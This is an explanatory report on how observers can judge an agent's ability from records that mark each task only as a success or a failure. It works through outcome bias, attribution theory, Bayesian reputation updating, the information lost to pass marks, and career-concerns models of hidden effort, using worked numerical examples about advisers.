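# Telling bad luck from bad judgement in success-or-failure records

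## The problem: one visible result, several hidden causes

In many lines of work, the people who judge a performance see only the result. An employer knows whether a project succeeded, but not how hard anyone worked on it, how difficult it was, or how much of the result was due to chance. Economists and psychologists have studied what someone in that position can reasonably infer, and how people behave when they know that a failure will count against them. In this report, the *agent* carries out a task or gives advice, and the *observer* judges the agent by the result. The observer may be an employer, a client, a board, a voter or a whole labour market. A *binary record* is a list of the agent's tasks, each marked only as a success or a failure.

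Suppose an adviser recommends that her company buy a smaller rival. The company will gain £30 million if the purchase succeeds and lose £20 million if it fails. The board follows her recommendation, and the purchase fails. The board now has to decide what to think of the adviser, and perhaps whether to listen to her next time.

Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, start from the same problem. Their examples are an investment officer who may take an acquisition to a committee, an engineer who may certify a technology that nobody has run at scale, and a product team that may advise a launch. The organisation sees the recommendation and later learns whether the project worked, but it does not see the information the specialist had. If the specialist quietly decides not to propose a project, there is no result to observe.

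### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

Whether the adviser's recommendation was good depends on what she could have known when she made it. With £30 million to gain and £20 million to lose, buying pays on average whenever the chance of success is above 20/(30 + 20), or 40 per cent. (Lukyanov and colleagues' model has the same threshold, the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible gain and loss.) If the evidence at the time pointed to a 55 per cent chance, the purchase was worth £7.5 million on average and she was right to recommend it, even though 45 of every 100 such purchases fail. If the evidence pointed to a 25 per cent chance, her recommendation cost the company £7.5 million on average, although one such purchase in four succeeds.

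That makes four combinations of decision and outcome. The statistician Mark Otto names each one in "Winning Isn't the Only Thing" (2026), a column in the magazine *Amstat News*. "Bad beat" is poker slang for losing a hand the player had good reason to expect to win.

| | Purchase succeeds | Purchase fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Good recommendation** (55% chance of success) | Deserved win: 55 in 100 | Bad beat: 45 in 100 |
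| **Bad recommendation** (25% chance of success) | Dumb luck: 25 in 100 | Just deserts: 75 in 100 |

The board knows whether the outcome was good or bad and wants to know whether the decision process was sound. Otto worries most about dumb luck, where a flawed process leads to a good outcome, because the reward comes before anyone notices the flaw. He gives an example from duck hunting management. In a dry year with few ducks, a statistical model surprisingly prescribed a generous hunting season, and the technical team accepted it. The regulators then chose not to use the full season. Otto leaves open whether this was a deserved win or dumb luck, which suggests that the quality of a process can be hard to judge even for people who know the case well.

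Misreading a record of successes and failures does harm whether the error is too harsh or too generous. *BAD decisions and SAD outcomes*, a University of Stirling blog post on football managers, points out that good decision-makers lose their jobs through bad luck and poor ones get promoted through good luck.

In the fifth century BC, Herodotus had an adviser to the Persian king Xerxes argue that a well-laid plan is no worse for having failed, since "it is only chance that has baffled the design", and that someone who plans badly and succeeds has been lucky. Poker players use the word "resulting" to criticise judging how well a hand was played by who won the money. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) takes the same view, and cites management writers who go as far as calling outcomes "irrelevant as a measure of decision quality".

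That goes too far for the board. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, explain why by sorting the facts about a decision according to who knows them. "Actor information" is what only the decision-maker knew at the time, "judge information" is what only the judge knows afterwards, and "joint information" is what both know. The outcome is judge information. If the board had every relevant fact that the adviser had, the failure could add nothing to its opinion of her recommendation. But the board never saw whether her figure was 55 or 25 per cent. That figure is actor information, and a failure makes the lower one more likely.

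According to Baron and Hershey, people can also legitimately use outcomes to learn about the odds in similar cases. For example, drawing cards from a deck teaches something to a person who has no idea what share of it is red, but a person who knows the deck is ordinary and puts each card back learns nothing about the odds.

So the failure should count for something, but it is hard to say how much. *Outcome bias* means letting a result change one's view of a decision by more than the information in the result warrants. One way to avoid it is to present the facts without the result. Amstat News describes a circle of leading poker players who reviewed their difficult hands this way. A player had to lay out the situation without revealing what she did or how the hand ended. A board can rarely do this, since the failure is usually why it is discussing the adviser.

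### Ability, effort, task difficulty and luck

Even if the board could establish that the recommendation was poor, it would not yet know why. The standard list of explanations comes from attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people account for events. In 1971, Weiner and five colleagues built on Fritz Heider's 1958 work to propose four causes of success and failure: ability, effort, task difficulty and luck (Weiner, 1979, *A Theory of Motivation for Some Classroom Experiences*).

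*Ability* is the lasting quality of the agent that the observer wants to know about. Simple models give it only two values, high and low. An adviser's ability shows up as *judgement*, which is how often she makes the better decision, given what anyone could have known at the time. *Effort* is how hard she worked on this task, for example whether she read the rival's contracts or skimmed them. She chooses it, and the board usually cannot see it. *Task difficulty* is how unlikely success is for an agent of given ability and effort. *Luck* is everything else that affected the result, such as a currency that fell the month after the purchase.

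These causes differ in how long they last, which Weiner links to what people expect to happen next. Ability lasts, and the difficulty of a given kind of task usually does too, although an employer can change it, for example by moving a salesperson to another territory. Luck and the effort someone made on one occasion do not last. This matters to the board because its decision is about the adviser's next recommendation. The failure is a poor guide to what she will do next year if the currency caused the purchase to fail, but a rather good one if she cannot read a balance sheet.

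Weiner acknowledges that his scheme has limits. It describes the causes that people perceive, which may not be the real ones. It also leaves out mood, fatigue, illness and help from other people, all of which can decide a result. In the classroom studies he reviewed, luck was not among the main causes people gave, though he thought it might be prominent in careers and sport. If people seldom think of luck unprompted, their own explanations of success and failure are somewhat suspect.

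Advisers are hard to judge by results because they rarely carry out their own advice, so the results also depend on other people. *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an expert who approves a project and a client who then implements it. An unsound project always fails. A sound one succeeds with a probability that rises with the client's effort. The public sees whether the project succeeds, but not whether it was sound or how much effort the client made. A failure can therefore mean that the expert misjudged the project, that the client did too little, or that a sound and well-run project had bad luck. A success proves that the project was sound, but not that the expert is good, because even the less able expert in this model is right more than half the time.

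A success can also hide how difficult a project was. In the model in *Reputation without a Control Group* (2026), an adviser assesses a project's difficulty, and a worker chooses between a standard and an intensive method. The intensive method always delivers the output, so when the worker uses it, nobody can tell from the output whether the standard method would have been enough, and therefore whether a warning of difficulty was sound.

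Different mixtures of these causes can produce the same record of successes and failures. A mediocre adviser who sticks to easy acquisitions and an excellent one who takes on hard ones may each succeed six times in ten, and an observer who sees only the results cannot tell them apart.

### From a result to a reputation

How far should one failure move the board? Bayes' rule answers this, provided the board is willing to state its assumptions. In the textbook form that Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, uses, the probability of a claim in the light of some evidence is the probability of the claim and the evidence together, divided by the probability of the evidence. Write this out once for "the adviser has high ability" and once for "the adviser has low ability", then divide the first by the second. The probability of the evidence cancels, which leaves:

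**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

The odds are the probability of high ability divided by the probability of low ability. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result if ability is high, divided by its probability if ability is low.

To apply this to the failed purchase, suppose that nine in ten of a high-ability adviser's recommendations are of the good kind, with a 55 per cent chance of success, and that the rest are of the bad kind, with a 25 per cent chance. For a low-ability adviser the split is five and five. Then 48 per cent of the high-ability adviser's recommendations fail, against 60 per cent of the low-ability adviser's. If the board began by thinking high and low ability equally likely, its old odds were 1, and after the failure:

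New odds = 1 × (0.48 / 0.60) = 0.8
Probability of high ability = 0.8 / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 44 per cent

The agent's *reputation* is the observer's current probability that the agent has high ability. The loss of £20 million has lowered it from 50 to 44 per cent. The drop is small because luck also affects the result after the recommendation is made, shrinking a gap of 40 percentage points in judgement between the two kinds of adviser to a gap of 12 points in failure rates. On these numbers, 58 per cent of failed purchases followed a good recommendation.

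The weak point is that the board cannot work out the two failure rates from a single failure. They depend on its assumptions about the hidden causes, namely the difficulty of such purchases, the effort that advisers usually make and the part that chance plays. A director who believes that a competent adviser hardly ever fails at a purchase like this one will think much less of her, while a colleague who believes that almost nobody could have made it work will barely change his mind. Both may be applying Bayes' rule correctly, which is why an agent can have different reputations with different observers.

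In economics, Fama (1980) argued in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* that managers have a stake in how their firm does because their past successes and failures are information about their talent and so affect their future wages. Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (written in 1982, published in 1999) turned Fama's argument into a formal model and found that these career motives can harm the firm as well as help it. In psychology, Baron and Hershey found that people judge a decision by its result even when they know the odds the decision-maker faced.

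Research since then has taken several forms, each with different limits. A theoretical model can establish the most that an observer who reasons correctly could learn from a record, but its author has to assume the odds. Laboratory experimenters set the odds and can announce them, so they can measure how much people overweight a result, but usually nobody's career is at stake. Field data come from clubs, companies, hospitals and elections, where people do lose their jobs. But field researchers, like the board, mostly can't observe effort and difficulty, so they have to look for cases in which little except chance separated the successes from the failures.

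## What a single success or failure can show about ability

The failed purchase lowered the adviser's reputation from 50 to 44 per cent, assuming odds suited to one large, risky deal. Most advisers have a longer record. To see what a board could learn from one, suppose an adviser regularly chooses which of two contractors should run a project. High-ability advisers choose the better contractor 90 per cent of the time, and low-ability advisers 60 per cent. A project succeeds 70 per cent of the time with the better contractor and 40 per cent with the worse one. The board knows these four figures, which is more than most boards know, but sees only whether each project succeeded.

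The two kinds of adviser then have these success rates:

High ability: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67

Low ability: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58

Luck narrows the gap between the two kinds of adviser, as it did with the purchase. Here the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points in their choices to nine in their results.

### One failure

Suppose the board starts from even odds and the first project fails. The likelihood ratio is 0.33/0.42, or about 0.79, so the probability that she has high ability falls to 0.79/1.79, which is again 44 per cent. If the project had succeeded, the ratio would have been 0.67/0.58, or about 1.16, and the probability would have risen to 54 per cent.

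An adviser whose first project fails may still have chosen the better contractor. In 1,000 first projects, with each kind of adviser choosing for half, the advisers pick the better contractor for 750 and the worse one for 250. Of the 750 projects, 225 fail, and of the 250, 150 fail. So 225 of the 375 failures, or 60 per cent, follow a good choice. A board that treated every failure as a mistake would be wrong more often than right. Even among low-ability advisers, 43 per cent of failures follow a good choice.

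Suppose the board could find out which contractor was better. If she had chosen badly, the likelihood ratio would be 0.1/0.4 and her reputation would fall to 20 per cent. If she had chosen well, the ratio would be 0.9/0.6 and her reputation would rise to 60 per cent, even though the project failed. The 44 per cent is the average of these two, weighted by how likely each is after a failure: 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44. The failure changes the board's opinion so little because the board can't tell from it whether to think better of her or much worse.

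### How many results it takes

If the projects are independent once ability is fixed, a board can combine several results by multiplying their likelihood ratios or, more easily, by adding the logarithms of the ratios. Alan Turing used this method when breaking codes in 1940 and 1941, according to his statistical assistant Good (1979) in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*. Turing called his unit of evidence the ban. A tenth of a ban, or deciban, multiplies the odds by about 5/4, and Good describes it in *Weight of Evidence* as about the smallest amount of evidence that human judgement can perceive. One failed project is about one deciban of evidence against the adviser, and one success is a little over half a deciban in her favour, so on Good's reckoning a director who feels strongly about a single result is almost certainly overreacting.

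In natural logarithms, a success adds 0.144 to the log of the odds and a failure subtracts 0.241. A high-ability adviser succeeds 67 per cent of the time, so on average each of her projects adds

0.67 × 0.144 − 0.33 × 0.241 ≈ 0.017.

Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler information. According to Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Turing saw that it can be used to forecast how many trials an investigation will need. Suppose the board wants odds of 19 to 1, or 95 per cent confidence, that the adviser has high ability. The logarithm of 19 is 2.94, and dividing that by 0.017 gives roughly 170 projects. At ten projects a year, she would need 17 years. This forecast assumes that her ability doesn't change in that time and that all four of the board's figures are right.

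Shorter records leave the board close to where it began. This is what ten projects do to a reputation that starts at 50 per cent:

| Successes in ten projects | Probability of high ability |
|---|---|
| 4 | 30% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 6 | 48% |
| 7 | 57% |
| 8 | 66% |
| 10 | 81% |

High-ability advisers average 6.7 successes in ten and low-ability advisers average 5.8, so most records from both groups fall in the middle of the table.

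The main reason for the slowness is that information depends on the square of the gap between the two success rates. When the gap is small, a good approximation to the information per project is

gap² / (2 × average success rate × average failure rate),

which here gives 0.09²/(2 × 0.625 × 0.375), or 0.017 again. Halve the gap and the board needs about four times as many projects. That is why luck, by narrowing the gap, costs the board so much. If the board could check each choice directly, the average information would be 0.9 × ln(1.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.25), or 0.226, and 13 choices would do. One choice that the board can check is worth about 13 results that it can only count.

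A cleverer way of reading the results would hardly reduce the number of projects needed. A board could keep a running total of the evidence and stop as soon as the odds reached a fixed level in either direction. The statisticians Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. A board that stopped at 19 to 1 for or against would need between 150 and 160 projects on average, whichever kind of adviser it had. This is slightly fewer than 173 because the board would sometimes stop early at the wrong answer.

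These figures are also averages, and the spread around them is wide. Turing found that when many small pieces of evidence add up, the variance of the total, measured in natural logarithms, is about twice its mean. Good reports that this made the spread "disconcertingly large" in radar and in Turing's own work. After 173 projects, only about half of the high-ability advisers have odds of 19 to 1 or better in favour of high ability. Nearly one in five has odds above 150 to 1, while about one in nine has had such poor luck that the board, reasoning correctly, thinks she probably has low ability.

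Even people who work with statistics find it hard to believe how little a single success or failure shows about ability. For *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (1985), Abelson asked psychologists at Yale to estimate how much of the variance in whether a major league baseball player gets a hit in a single turn at bat comes from differences in skill between batters. The median of 61 answers was 25 per cent, but Abelson calculated about a third of one per cent. Batters' true averages cluster around 0.270 with a standard deviation of about 0.025, so the share is 0.025²/(0.27 × 0.73). In a draft reply of 1986, the biostatistician James Hanley did not dispute the calculation, but he suspected that the wording had inflated the guesses and that asking about "batting averages" instead of "skill differentials" might have brought quite different ones.

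The same calculation gives 0.9 per cent for the advisers. Abelson argued that skill still matters because a batter comes to the plate hundreds of times, so the effect of skill builds up while luck partly cancels out. Over 100 projects, ability would account for nearly half of the variance in advisers' success rates, but a board often has to decide after three.

### Why a rare failure is stronger evidence

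The adviser's failure cost her 6 points of reputation, but a success would have gained her only 3.6. This follows from Bayes' rule. Before the project, the board cannot expect its opinion of her to rise or fall on average, because if it did, it should have changed that opinion already. Across both kinds of adviser, projects succeed 62.5 per cent of the time, and the possible gain and loss balance: 0.625 × 3.6 = 0.375 × 6. The less likely result therefore changes her reputation more. Success and failure change it by the same amount only when the board thinks them equally likely, which seldom happens.

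Good gives an example in which a loaded die lands on six one time in three and a fair die one time in six. A six therefore doubles the odds that the die is loaded. Any other number reduces those odds only to 4/5 of what they were, because a loaded die lands on another number two times in three and a fair die five times in six. It takes about three throws without a six to cancel the effect of one six.

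The difficulty of the work affects how much a single result shows, even if the gap in success rates between the two kinds of adviser stays at nine points. On much easier work, where high ability brings success 99 per cent of the time and low ability 90 per cent, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.01/0.10 and takes an adviser's reputation from 50 to 9 per cent, while a success lifts it only to 52. On very hard work, where the success rates are 10 and 1 per cent, a success lifts her reputation to 91 per cent and a failure lowers it only to 48. A board can therefore reasonably forgive an adviser for failing at something that nearly everybody fails at, but lose faith in her if she fails at something that good advisers almost never get wrong.

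A rare failure is strong evidence of low ability only if less able agents fail much more often than able ones. Suppose that projects fail only because of storms, and that this happens to high-ability advisers 2 per cent of the time and low-ability advisers 2.2 per cent. Failure is then as rare as in many easy jobs, but its likelihood ratio is 0.91, so it lowers an adviser's reputation only to 48 per cent. How hard agents work also changes both failure rates, and therefore the ratio.

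In *Who knows what?*, Mercier, Morin and colleagues built a model of this kind for quiz questions and fitted it to the guesses of 848 Americans. Each participant learned that a stranger had answered one question correctly, then predicted which of 14 other questions on the same theme the stranger would know. The fitted model follows the same pattern as the dice. For a question that about four in five people would get wrong, a correct answer raises the model's estimate of the stranger's knowledge by 1.15 standard deviations, while a wrong answer lowers it by only 0.25.

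The participants' average predictions came close to the truth, and the Bayesian model described them better than two simpler rules of thumb did. Part of that accuracy probably came from knowing which of the other 14 questions were easy, and that part is weak evidence of how well they judged the stranger. Their average estimates of difficulty had a correlation of 0.95 with the real difficulty. Mercier and colleagues could therefore treat difficulty as known, which a board that commissions a new kind of project usually cannot do.

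### Why the causes cannot be separated

If the board waits long enough, luck averages out and it can estimate the adviser's success rate as precisely as it likes. But the success rate is the only thing it can estimate. Suppose that each project has the same chance *s* of success. Then any particular record with *k* successes in *n* projects has the probability

*s*^*k* × (1 − *s*)^(*n* − *k*),

whatever order the successes came in. Ability, effort and difficulty all affect *s*, but none of them appears anywhere else in the formula. Two explanations that give the same *s* therefore give every possible record the same probability. The likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1 after each result, and it's still 1 after ten thousand.

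Suppose that an adviser's record settles at 58 per cent. At least three explanations fit it perfectly:

| Explanation | Chooses the better contractor | Success with the better contractor | Success with the worse contractor | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability, ordinary projects | 60% | 70% | 40% | 58% |
| High ability, harder projects | 90% | 60% | 40% | 58% |
| High ability, but she skims the bids | 60% | 70% | 40% | 58% |

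About 170 projects were enough, on average, to tell 67 per cent from 58 per cent when the board knew what each figure meant. But the board can't tell these three rows apart, however many projects it counts. It needs other information, such as the bids she read, the hours she spent on them, or what other advisers achieved on the same projects. A change in her success rate over time is ambiguous too. If the rate drops in the spring, she may have stopped trying, or the projects may have become harder.

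Examiners have the same problem, since a student who gets half the answers right may be weak or may have sat a hard paper. Their standard tool is the Rasch model, which dates from 1960. It places ability and difficulty on one scale and makes success depend on the difference between them:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance of success is 50 per cent. In the advisers' case, a success rate of 67 per cent corresponds to log-odds of 0.71, and 58 per cent to log-odds of 0.32. High ability therefore adds 0.39 to the log-odds, and making the projects harder by 0.39 exactly cancels that advantage.

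Adding 5 to everyone's ability and 5 to the difficulty of every task changes none of the differences between ability and difficulty, so every predicted success rate stays the same. No data can therefore show which set of values is right. Zeileis (2024) explains in *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* that statisticians deal with this by fixing a zero point, for example by making the difficulties add up to zero. The choice of zero is a convention, and it does no harm when everyone sits the same exam. The students' absolute abilities remain unknown, but the differences between them do not depend on where the zero is.

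When people do different tasks, their success rates alone can't show who is more able. Suppose that Anna advises only on railways and succeeds 67 per cent of the time, while Ben advises only on hospitals and succeeds 58 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of project are equally difficult, Anna is better. But in a model where the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty, raising both Ben's ability and the difficulty of hospital projects by 0.39 leaves the predicted success rates unchanged and makes the two advisers equally able. Raising both by 1 instead makes Ben the better adviser. To choose between these explanations, a board needs information about hospitals and railways that isn't in the two records. Including effort in the model makes the choice harder, because each success rate then depends on three unknown quantities.

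Zeileis shows how much can depend on such outside knowledge. At the University of Innsbruck, 729 students took a 13-question mathematics exam in two groups, one straight after the other. The topics were the same for both groups, but some of the questions differed. To compare the groups, Zeileis had to assume that at least one question, which psychometricians call an anchor, was equally hard for both. With the first question as the anchor, nearly all the others seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups. When Zeileis analysed the same answers with the tenth question as the anchor, only three questions seemed to differ much.

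Zeileis preferred the tenth question as the anchor because it asked both groups to solve a system of three linear equations, and only the coefficients varied. An automatic method picked the twelfth question instead and led to much the same conclusion, that the second group had a somewhat harder exam. This agreement is reassuring, but such methods also rest on an assumption about how the difficulties differ, and Zeileis notes that there is no consensus on the best one. A board comparing Anna with Ben needs an anchor too, such as a few projects on which both have advised.

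### What a pass mark throws away

In many organisations, somebody knew how far a project came in under or over budget, for example £2 million under or £9 million over, before a report recorded it only as a success or a failure. If the results follow a normal distribution, we can calculate how much information this loses.

Suppose that an adviser's results vary around her long-run average with a standard deviation of σ, and that the board wants to estimate that average. With *n* graded results, the variance of its estimate is σ²/*n*. Now suppose the board learns only whether each result was above a pass mark that lies *t* standard deviations from her average. It can estimate her pass rate *p*, with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. To turn this into an estimate of her average, it needs to know how quickly the pass rate changes when the average changes. That rate is φ(*t*)/σ, where φ(*t*) is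 the height of the standard normal curve at *t*. Dividing the variance of the pass rate by the square of this rate gives the variance of the new estimate:

σ² × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*n* × φ(*t*)²)

Comparing it with σ²/*n* gives the share of the information that the pass mark keeps:

**share kept = φ(*t*)² / (*p*(1 − *p*))**

When the pass mark equals her average, φ is 0.399 and *p* is 0.5, so the share is 0.159/0.25, which is 2/π or about 64 per cent. No single pass mark can keep more. When the mark is two standard deviations from her average, φ is 0.054 and the share is only 13 per cent.

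| Distance of pass mark from the average | Less common result | Information kept | Pass-or-fail results worth 100 graded ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 1 | 16% | 44% | 228 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 13% | 763 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.5% | about 6,900 |

Researchers lose information in the same way when they divide people into "high" and "low" groups. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, found that splitting one variable at its mean typically loses as much statistical power as discarding 38 per cent of the cases, and splitting it anywhere else loses more. The exact percentages apply to normally distributed data. If a few results are extremely good or bad, using a pass mark can lose much less information, because extreme results also distort an average.

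A single failure is stronger evidence of low ability when failures are rare, but the table shows that the pass marks that make failure rare also keep the least information. Suppose that low ability lowers an adviser's average result by a quarter of a standard deviation. If the pass mark is at the high-ability average, high-ability advisers fail 50 per cent of the time and low-ability advisers 60 per cent, and one failure lowers a reputation from 50 to 46 per cent. If the mark is two standard deviations lower, the failure rates are 2.3 and 4 per cent, and one failure lowers the reputation from 50 to 36 per cent. But at that mark the board will see only about three failures in 100 projects, and it will learn almost nothing from the other 97 results. A graded record would have shown which of those 97 only just passed.

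The board could keep most of the information by using even rough grades. Three bands of equal size would keep 79 per cent of it, and four would keep 86 per cent. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, a statistical note in the *BMJ*, also recommends several categories over two.

A commenter on *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026), a statistics blog post, argues that having to make a yes-or-no decision doesn't justify measuring performance only as pass or fail. An athletics coach must either pick a runner for the Olympics or leave her out, but still uses a stopwatch that shows her time, rather than one marked only "fast" and "slow". The example answers people who sometimes defend a pass mark on the grounds that a board must either keep an adviser or dismiss her.

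Grades make the board's estimate more precise, but they do not separate the causes. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) finds the same problem in questionnaires with graded answers. A change in a group's ability can produce the same data as a change in the difficulty of its questions, unless the researcher knows that some questions work the same way for everyone.

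Grades have another advantage when the board has a good idea of how hard its advisers work. Katok and Siemsen (2011), in *Why Genius Leads to Adversity*, point out that an observer with a continuous measure of performance can subtract the contribution she expects from the agent's actions. If the usual amount of preparation adds £1 million to a project's profit, the board can subtract £1 million and judge the adviser on what remains. If the board knows only that the project failed, it has no figure to subtract from. It can only work out how likely failure was for a high-ability and a low-ability adviser who had prepared that much, and extra preparation may change one of those probabilities more than the other.

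## When effort is hidden

Subtracting the effort that an observer expects is the central step in Holmstrom's model of *career concerns*, meaning an agent's interest in what today's result will make future employers believe about her. Her output in each period is a sum:

**output = ability + effort + noise**

Neither the agent nor employers know her ability, but they start with the same estimate of it. Only she knows how hard she works. Employers pay her in advance, and competition between them pushes her wage up to the output they expect. Her wage this year doesn't depend on this year's result, so her only reason to work hard is that a good result will raise her later wages.

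Suppose employers think an adviser's ability adds about £2 million a year to profits, with a standard deviation of £1 million, and that luck has a standard deviation of £2 million. They also expect her effort to add £1 million. If profits rise by £4 million, they subtract £1 million for effort, which leaves £3 million from ability and luck, £1 million more than they expected. Luck varies more than ability does, so they attribute only 1²/(1² + 2²), or a fifth, of the extra £1 million to ability. Their estimate of her ability rises from £2 million to £2.2 million.

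If the adviser makes less effort, profits will be £1 million lower on average. Employers cannot see why, so they still subtract the £1 million they attribute to effort, and their estimate of her ability ends up £200,000 too low. If next year's wage falls by the same £200,000, and she values the evenings she would lose at £100,000, she is better off making the effort. Employers can work this out too, so they are right to expect it. In Holmstrom's words, "the manager cannot fool the market", but she still has to make the effort to avoid being underrated.

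Her choice would be the same if employers expected no effort. An extra £1 million of output would still add £200,000 to their estimate of her ability, because that fifth depends only on how much ability and luck vary. That fraction shrinks as her record grows, to a fifteenth after ten years. Holmstrom proves that effort fades towards zero if ability never changes, but settles at a positive level if ability drifts, because employers then always have more to learn.

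### Why a binary result changes the calculation

A board that sees only success or failure cannot make this subtraction, and the likelihood ratio it uses instead depends on the effort it expects. Suppose that without preparation a project succeeds 50 per cent of the time for high-ability advisers and 30 per cent for low-ability ones, and that thorough preparation adds 40 points for both. Effort simply adds to ability here, as it does in Holmstrom's model. Starting from even odds, the board reaches these conclusions:

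| Preparation the board expects | Success rate, high ability | Success rate, low ability | Reputation after success | Reputation after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 63% | 42% |
| Thorough | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |

An adviser whom the board believes to have prepared thoroughly has 31 points of reputation at stake, against 21 for one whom it believes to have done nothing. Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If *r* is her reputation beforehand, then

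**reputation at stake = *r*(1 − *r*) × (gap between the two success rates) / (average success rate × average failure rate)**

Effort can therefore change the stakes by widening or narrowing the gap between able and less able advisers, and by making success closer to certain, which makes failure more surprising. In the table, the gap stays at 20 points and only the surprise changes.

Katok and Siemsen conclude that when the result is binary, an agent can succeed in manipulating what the observer learns. Their agent knows her own ability and chooses how hard a task to take on, and the conclusion does not carry over to hidden effort in general. If the board guesses the adviser's effort correctly, it is not fooled, and neither are Holmstrom's employers. In the row for thorough preparation, the adviser's average reputation after the project is 0.8 × 56 + 0.2 × 25, which is still 50 per cent.

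A pass mark loses information about ability, but it can also make people work harder. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, give the example of a student whose talent is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 5. Her grade equals her talent, plus 1 if she works, and employers will pay her what they believe her talent to be. Suppose she dislikes working as much as losing half a unit of pay. If employers see the grade and expect no work, she gains from working only if her talent is 0, because she then looks like a 1. Her expected gain is a third, which is less than a half, so she doesn't work. Now suppose employers see only whether she scored at least 1. If they expect her to work, a pass earns her 2, the average talent, and a fail earns nothing. Working removes a one-in-three chance of failing, which is worth two-thirds to her, so she works. Everybody then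 passes, and employers learn nothing about anyone's talent. The paper also shows that full grades produce more effort when talent and luck follow well-behaved distributions such as the normal, so the example is something of a special case.

### When the client supplies the effort

An adviser's reputation can also depend on someone else's effort. In *Endogenous Vindication*, an expert approves projects and her client carries them out. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) first presented this model in *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* and rebuilt it in 2026. In the 2026 version, half of all projects are sound, and the expert assesses a project correctly with probability *H* if she has high ability and *L* if she has low ability. If her assessment is favourable, she may certify the project, and the client then chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1. A sound project succeeds with probability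 *e*, and an unsound one always fails.

A certified project therefore succeeds with probability *eH* for a high-ability expert and *eL* for a low-ability one. Putting these into Bayes' rule gives

reputation after success = *reH* / (*reH* + (1 − *r*)*eL*) = *rH* / (*rH* + (1 − *r*)*L*)

reputation after failure = *r*(1 − *eH*) / (*r*(1 − *eH*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *eL*))

Effort cancels from the formula for success, because it multiplies both kinds of expert's chances by the same number. It does not cancel from the formula for failure. With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 and even odds at the start, the results are:

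| Client's effort | Projects that fail | Failed projects that were sound | Reputation after success | Reputation after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 25% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Half | 63% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| One fifth | 85% | 71% | 0.60 | 0.48 |

When the client does everything possible, every sound project succeeds, so a failure proves that the expert was wrong. The expert has a good excuse if the client does little, because most failed projects were then sound. The public can work out how much effort the client will make from how burdensome that effort is for him and how far he trusts the expert.

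Suppose the expert's ordinary work pays £50,000 a year plus £1,000 for each percentage point of reputation. If she says nothing, she keeps her £100,000. If she certifies a project, her wage afterwards is still £100,000 on average, whatever the client does, but the risk depends on the client's effort. With half effort, the lowest her wage can fall is £94,000. With full effort, it has a one-in-four chance of falling to £70,000, so an expert who dislikes risk prefers a client who makes half effort.

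Lukyanov and Vlasova use this to prove that better tools can leave the client worse off. When tools make effort easier for him, he works harder, so each project is worth more, and the expert's payoff in the model rises with his gain. But a failure also does her more damage, and this can outweigh everything else. An expert who would have certified every favourable project when effort was harder then certifies none, and the client loses the projects he used to have.

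If starting a project becomes cheaper, for example because a licence fee drops, the client's effort and the meaning of a failure stay the same, so experts give at least as much advice as before. The same is true if effort becomes easier but the client can't change how hard he works. Easier effort does harm only because the client chooses to work harder.

Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that this can happen but do not claim that it is common. Their construction allows the expert to be very risk-averse and to care a great deal about her career, and it requires that she cannot insure her future wages. Neither she nor the public knows her ability, so her silence does not suggest that she knows it is low. She cannot certify a project she thinks unsound, and the client cannot go ahead without a certificate, so the result applies only to good projects that never start.

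The assumption that half of all projects are sound also matters. If 70 per cent were sound, high-ability experts would reach a favourable assessment 66 per cent of the time and low-ability experts 54 per cent, so the assessments would be evidence of ability. Finally, the model assumes that the public learns nothing about the expert while she is silent. Lukyanov and Vlasova relax this assumption by letting occasional reports on her ordinary work reach the public. These reports eventually reveal her true ability, but if one appears in only one period out of 50, the average wait for her next project can be 50 periods or more, and the client never recovers what he lost in the meantime.

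The 2025 version, in which the expert knew her own ability, had a different main result. Lukyanov and Vlasova argued that clients work harder for experts they trust, so a failure is stronger evidence against a respected expert and she becomes more reluctant to recommend anything risky. The 2026 version drops this as a general claim. More effort still makes failure worse for an expert of any given reputation, but a respected expert starts with a higher reputation. When the client's costs are quadratic, she still has a better reputation after a failure than a less respected expert would. Under some further conditions the earlier pattern reverses, and experts advise only when their reputation is above a threshold. Without those conditions there may be no single threshold, and a success can even raise an expert's reputation into a range where she stops advising.

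### When expectations of effort confirm themselves

The public in that model can predict the client's effort from his costs. Effort is harder to predict when the agent makes it herself for the sake of her reputation, because her gain depends on what the market already expects of her. Gan and Li (2026), in *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns*, study an employer who pays a bonus for success to a worker whose effort nobody else sees. The worker does not know his own ability, and future employers will judge him by whether the project succeeded.

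In one of their examples, a worker is equally likely to have high or low ability. If he makes no effort, he succeeds 10 per cent of the time, whatever his ability. Effort raises this to 80 per cent if his ability is high and 40 per cent if it is low. To put the example into pounds, suppose that effort costs him £50,000 and each percentage point of reputation is worth £1,000. Effort raises his chance of success by 50 percentage points on average, so he will make the effort only if success is worth at least £100,000 more to him than failure, counting both the bonus and his reputation.

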